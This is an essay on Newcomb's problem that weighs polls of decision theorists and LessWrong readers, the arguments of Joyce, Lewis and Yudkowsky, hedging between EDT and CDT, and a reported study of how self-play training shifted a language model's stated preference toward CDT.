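One natural use of the polls is to treat the specialists' answers as expert opinion. Decision theorists know the arguments on both sides, and more than twice as many of them choose both boxes as choose one. Someone who prefers one box after thinking about the problem only briefly might reasonably wonder what they have missed.

Carl Shulman, a one-boxer in a similar position, wrote *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* in 2013. In the 2009 PhilPapers results, undergraduates who took a side split about evenly, faculty favoured two-boxing, and decision theorists favoured it more strongly. If studying the arguments leads people towards the truth, this pattern is evidence for two-boxing.

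### Study, selection and leading voices

Shulman noted that faculty have been through more selection as well as more study. Selection could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. A student who finds CDT convincing can spend years working on the field's leading theory, while one who thinks one-boxing is obviously right may find the dispute silly, write a thesis on something else and never become a specialist.

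Decision theorists also lack a kind of feedback that makes some other experts worth trusting. Weather forecasters who are usually wrong soon find out, but playing Newcomb's problem a thousand times would not prove either camp wrong, because both predict about $1,000 for two-boxers and about $1,000,000 for one-boxers. Specialists can still find flaws in each other's arguments, and they have had decades to do so.

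Similar doubts apply to LessWrong. Shulman thought its readers were on average less philosophically sophisticated than professional philosophers. Almost all the site's posts on decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it, and he suspected that opinion might shift if academics made the case for two-boxing there or if the social pressure eased. The popularity of atheism and physicalism on the site doesn't explain its readers' preference for one-boxing, because both views correlate with two-boxing among philosophers.

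The comments on Shulman's post contain examples of both persuasion and selection. One reader thought two-boxing was obviously correct until they read LessWrong. Another found one-boxing obvious without Yudkowsky's help, and thought people who already reasoned that way were more likely to stay on the site.

A third commenter compared LessWrong to a university department with a leading proponent of some theory, whose colleagues unsurprisingly hold that theory more often than the rest of the field does. They may have heard better arguments for it, joined the department because they already agreed, or deferred to her. Academic decision theory has also had influential advocates, including David Lewis and James Joyce, both two-boxers. However, about a quarter of specialists who take a side are one-boxers, so a newcomer to the field is more likely than a newcomer to LessWrong to meet a serious opponent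 of the majority view.

Each group could also explain its majority by saying that its answer is correct. As one commenter pointed out, this explains nothing unless the group has some advantage in finding the correct answer. Philosophers can cite their training, and LessWrong's readers can cite work that many philosophers had not read, such as research on programs that inspect each other's source code before playing a game. Shulman guessed that reading this work would move new graduate students towards one-boxing, but doubted that it would turn a majority of almost three to one for two-boxing into nine to one for one-boxing.

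Another commenter predicted that philosophers might convert in large numbers once they saw a good enough account of timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares published their account of FDT in 2017, but the 2020 PhilPapers Survey found almost no change in comparable departments. This counts somewhat against the prediction, but three years is a short time in philosophy, and many respondents may not have read the paper.

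How strongly a majority supports its view depends on how likely that majority would have been if the view were wrong. Suppose you start out undecided, and think specialists would favour two-boxing with 80% probability if it were right and 20% if it were wrong. Learning that they favour it should raise your confidence in two-boxing from 50% to 80%. But if you think selection gave them a 60% chance of favouring it even if it were wrong, your confidence should rise only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Similarly, if Yudkowsky's advocacy would have produced a one-boxing majority on LessWrong whether or not he was right, the majority there is very weak evidence, however many people voted.

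In 2026, researchers tested whether training the language model Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself, with a scoring method that rewarded uncooperative play, would make it more sympathetic to CDT. In one question, they told it that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 LessWrong survey, and asked whether, given this, it agreed more with EDT or CDT. Kimi chose CDT in 11.8% of samples before the training and 25.4% afterwards. In an earlier training run, Kimi had described LessWrong as a community of "wannabe rationalists" while reasoning about this question, but further tests suggested that the training had probably not made it more hostile to the site in general.

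### Do two-boxers expect to fool the predictor?

We would have less reason to defer to two-boxers if they had misunderstood the problem. Some commenters on Oesterheld's list suspected that they had, and that they take both boxes because they expect to outwit the predictor. Leading defenders of CDT do not two-box for that reason.

Joyce imagines a psychologist who predicts whether people will refuse $1,000 and has already put $1,000,000 in the accounts of those she expects to refuse. Irene refuses the $1,000 and gets the million, while Rachel, a causal decision theorist, gets only the $1,000. Rachel doesn't claim she was unlucky. She knew that she was the type who takes the money and that the psychologist knew it too, so she reasonably expected her account to be empty. In that case, the $1,000 she took was the most she could get.

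Rachel also admits that she would have been better off as the type who refuses the thousand. Joyce sees no inconsistency, because when Rachel wishes to be like Irene, she is wishing for Irene's options, a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. If she had those options, she would still think it right to take the extra thousand. Lewis likewise says in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers do not claim to be surprised when they find the box empty: "We knew what to expect."

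Oesterheld proposed a subtler version of the suspicion in his May 2017 LessWrong post, *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a two-boxer who has announced their choice but not yet opened the opaque box should be willing to pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the box is empty. Oesterheld had always assumed that causal decision theorists would accept such bets, but he had begun to wonder whether some of them privately disbelieved the probabilities in the problem.

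He gave the example of a visit to the doctor. Some critics say that EDT advises staying at home, because people in doctors' waiting rooms are more likely to be ill than people elsewhere. But someone who goes for a routine check-up knows why they came, so the general statistics are a poor guide to their own case, and sitting down in the waiting room doesn't make them more worried about their health. A two-boxer might similarly feel, without saying so, that the predictor's record doesn't quite apply to them.

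One person who replied to Oesterheld thought that choosing one box would not make most people more confident that it contained the million, and that anyone whose confidence wouldn't rise should take both. For such people, the choice would give no evidence about what was in the box, so EDT and CDT would both recommend taking both boxes.

This explanation seems more plausible for the general public than for specialists. In the game show studies, most two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000, which is odd if they believed that only people who refused it were rich. One of Shulman's commenters started one-boxing partly because a rock-paper-scissors program on the *New York Times* website had predicted about two in three of their moves. Another played 20 rounds against it, winning five, losing four and tying the rest. But in Naito and Shirado's paid experiments, one-boxers and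 two-boxers gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, so distrust of the predictor can't fully explain two-boxing there.

### When doubt about the theory changes the choice

Even if the specialists have persuaded you that two-boxing is probably right, it may not follow that you should take both boxes. An earlier post by Shulman gives the example of a philosopher with 10% credence in one-boxing, who favours taking one box when the large prize is $1,000,000 and both when it is $2,000.

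To generalise the example, let c be your credence that one-boxing is right and M the large prize, and treat the predictor as perfect. If the one-boxers are right, taking one box gains you M − $1,000. If they are wrong, it costs you $1,000. One-boxing is therefore the better bet when

c × (M − 1,000) > (1 − c) × 1,000

which simplifies to M > 1,000 / c.

| Credence that one-boxing is right | Large prize above which one-boxing is the better bet |
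|---|---|
| 50% | $2,000 |
| 30% (about the share of 2009 specialists who took that side) | about $3,300 |
| 10% | $10,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000,000 |

By this reasoning, you should take both boxes in the standard problem only if you are more than 99.9% sure that two-boxing is right. Few philosophers seem to be that sure. About a third of the two-boxing faculty in 2009 only leaned towards their answer. Either they were reporting which choice they thought the correct theory recommends, or they do not weigh rival theories in this way. So their votes are better evidence of what they believe about the theory than of what they would do with a million dollars at stake.

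Hedging of this kind could explain LessWrong's one-boxing majority, since a reader might find CDT fairly plausible and still take one box. Shulman asked the forum's readers how confident they were, partly to test this. Most respondents were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, which suggests that they were not hedging. The test is weak, as he said, because someone can be certain that one-boxing is the sensible bet but unsure which theory is correct.

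The calculation assumes that a dollar at stake under one theory can be weighed against a dollar at stake under the other. MacAskill, Vallinder, Shulman, Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who worked with Oesterheld on the list of polls, defend this assumption in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. They argue that EDT and CDT disagree about probabilities, not about what is valuable. EDT weights the value of each outcome by its probability given the act, and CDT weights it by the probability that the act would bring it about. The values come from the person choosing, or from a moral theory they accept, so both calculations can use the same ones. Rival moral theories are harder to compare because they disagree about what is valuable.

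MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with two cases. In the first, the opaque box holds either a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease or nothing, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most people would presumably leave the gum. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either nothing or another million doses and a stick of gum. Here it seems reckless not to take both boxes. EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two in each case, so neither theory can explain why our intuitions change. Giving both theories some weight can explain it, because the stakes are much higher for EDT in the first case and for CDT in the second. MacAskill and colleagues also report running an experiment in which people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

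The wager concerns an altruist who may take one box or two, with one dose of the cure in the transparent box and ten or none in the opaque box. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many people similar enough to the altruist that their choices tend to match. Under EDT, the altruist should then also consider the patients those people could save, because taking one box is evidence that they will do the same. Under CDT, this evidence is irrelevant because the altruist's choice has no effect on anyone else's. The number of lives at stake therefore grows with the number of similar choosers under EDT but stays at one under CDT. With perfect predictors and perfectly matching choices, an altruist who gives EDT only a 1% chance of being right should take one box if there are at least twelve such choosers, since 0.01 × 12 × 9 lives is more than 0.99 × 1.

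Polls have a modest role in this argument. MacAskill and colleagues cite Bourget and Chalmers's survey for the claim that CDT has more supporters. They also argue that nobody should be nearly certain of CDT, since informed decision theorists disagree. The size of the minority hardly matters, because even a few serious dissenters would justify a 1% credence in the minority view.

But hedging also has problems. Someone who is unsure which decision theory is right will probably also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, and then how to handle the further uncertainty, with no obvious place to stop. A rival view is that people should follow whichever theory they find most likely. MacAskill and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out this view, and a decision theorist who holds it can consistently take both boxes with 60% confidence in causal decision theory.

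### Should the richer agent count as the more rational one?

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that two-boxing is probably right, mainly because one-boxers predictably leave with more money and, he holds, "rational agents should win". He answers the excuse that the predictor favours irrational people by saying that it rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Rachel, a two-boxer, could have had the million that Irene, a one-boxer, received if she had only been disposed to choose as Irene did. He thinks you should never claim to be more rational than someone if all you envy about them is their choice.

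Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, the box was empty, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quotes the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded that someone good at predicting behaviour can reward irrationality.

Comparing average winnings can mislead. Suppose black-haired players win $1,000,000 for pressing a button marked "black", blonde players win $100 for pressing one marked "blonde", and anyone who presses the wrong button gets nothing. If the two groups are the same size and 99% of each press their own button, those who press "black" average $990,000 and those who press "blonde" average $99. Yet blonde players who press "blonde" are choosing sensibly, since pressing "black" would have won them nothing. A fair comparison is between players who are alike in everything their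 choices don't affect, such as hair colour.

The two camps can agree on that principle and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, because each has to assume its own theory to win the argument. Causal decision theorists think the choice makes no difference to what is in the opaque box, so we should compare people who face the same contents, and two-boxers then always come out $1,000 ahead. Evidential decision theorists think the choice does make a difference in the sense that matters, so we should compare one-boxers who find a million dollars with two-boxers who find nothing in the opaque box.

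Lewis saw this and asked whether one-boxers must at least concede that a predictor could reward irrationality. He imagined one that leaves the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. If taking one box were irrational, the predictor would fill the box for one-boxers. Taking one box would then be strong evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it. If taking both boxes were irrational, the same reasoning would make it rational. If the options were tied, neither would be irrational, so the box would stay empty and taking both would be better by $1,000. Every case leads to a contradiction, so one-boxers can consistently deny that anyone could knowingly use a predictor against EDT in this way. Lewis, a two-boxer, called this a standoff.

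Replying to Shulman's post, Yudkowsky proposed that a problem is a fair test if the payoff depends on what people decide, not on how they decide. He compared the complaint that Newcomb's problem punishes rational people to saying that a cliff punishes people who rationally choose to jump off. Another commenter had suggested a predictor that gives an extra $10 million to anyone who does not use Yudkowsky's own theory. That would be unfair by his standard, because it rewards people for their theory and not for their decision.

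Causal decision theorists can instead count only problems where the payoff depends on the physical act. Yudkowsky grants that CDT would be a good strategy if nobody else reasoned as you do and others could learn about your reasoning only by watching what you did.

This condition is harder to meet for software, because a program can have many copies and other programs may be able to read its code. Agent foundations, the study of rational agency with future AI systems in mind, is largely concerned with such cases. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes CDT as the academic standard and aims for a theory better suited to generally intelligent agents that are part of the environment they reason about. If such an agent is a deterministic program, it can give only one output in a given situation.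 To compare its options, it has to consider what would follow from an output it logically cannot give.

Yudkowsky also argued that an AI built to take both boxes would change its own code to take one if it expected to meet such a predictor. CDT recommends this change, because making it before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box. Causal decision theorists and their opponents may therefore agree more about which agents to build than about which boxes to take. However, CDT gives an AI no reason to change its code because of predictions already made.

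Five months before he published the list of polls, Oesterheld (2017) raised a more general worry in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes* about how the debate could ever be settled if it fails at the basics. Newcomb's problem seems fundamental, and people on both sides find its solution obvious, yet they disagree about what it is. More votes on the same question are unlikely to help, since each side already knows that many informed people disagree with it.

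Some philosophers have tried to get past this standoff. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that evidential decision theorists' success in getting rich in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate EDT, because it does not generalise. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has a two-boxer conclude that the mark of rationality is creating wealth over the long run rather than having it. This standard favours two-boxers, who always leave with $1,000 more than a one-boxer would have got from the same boxes.

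Oesterheld later looked for different cases. In *Extracting money from causal decision theorists* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an offer that CDT recommends accepting although people who accept it lose money on average. They extend it to a series of choices that guarantees that a causal decision theorist loses money. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem who find the opaque box empty can say that $1,000 was the most they could have gained, but in these cases people who follow CDT end up poorer than they started.
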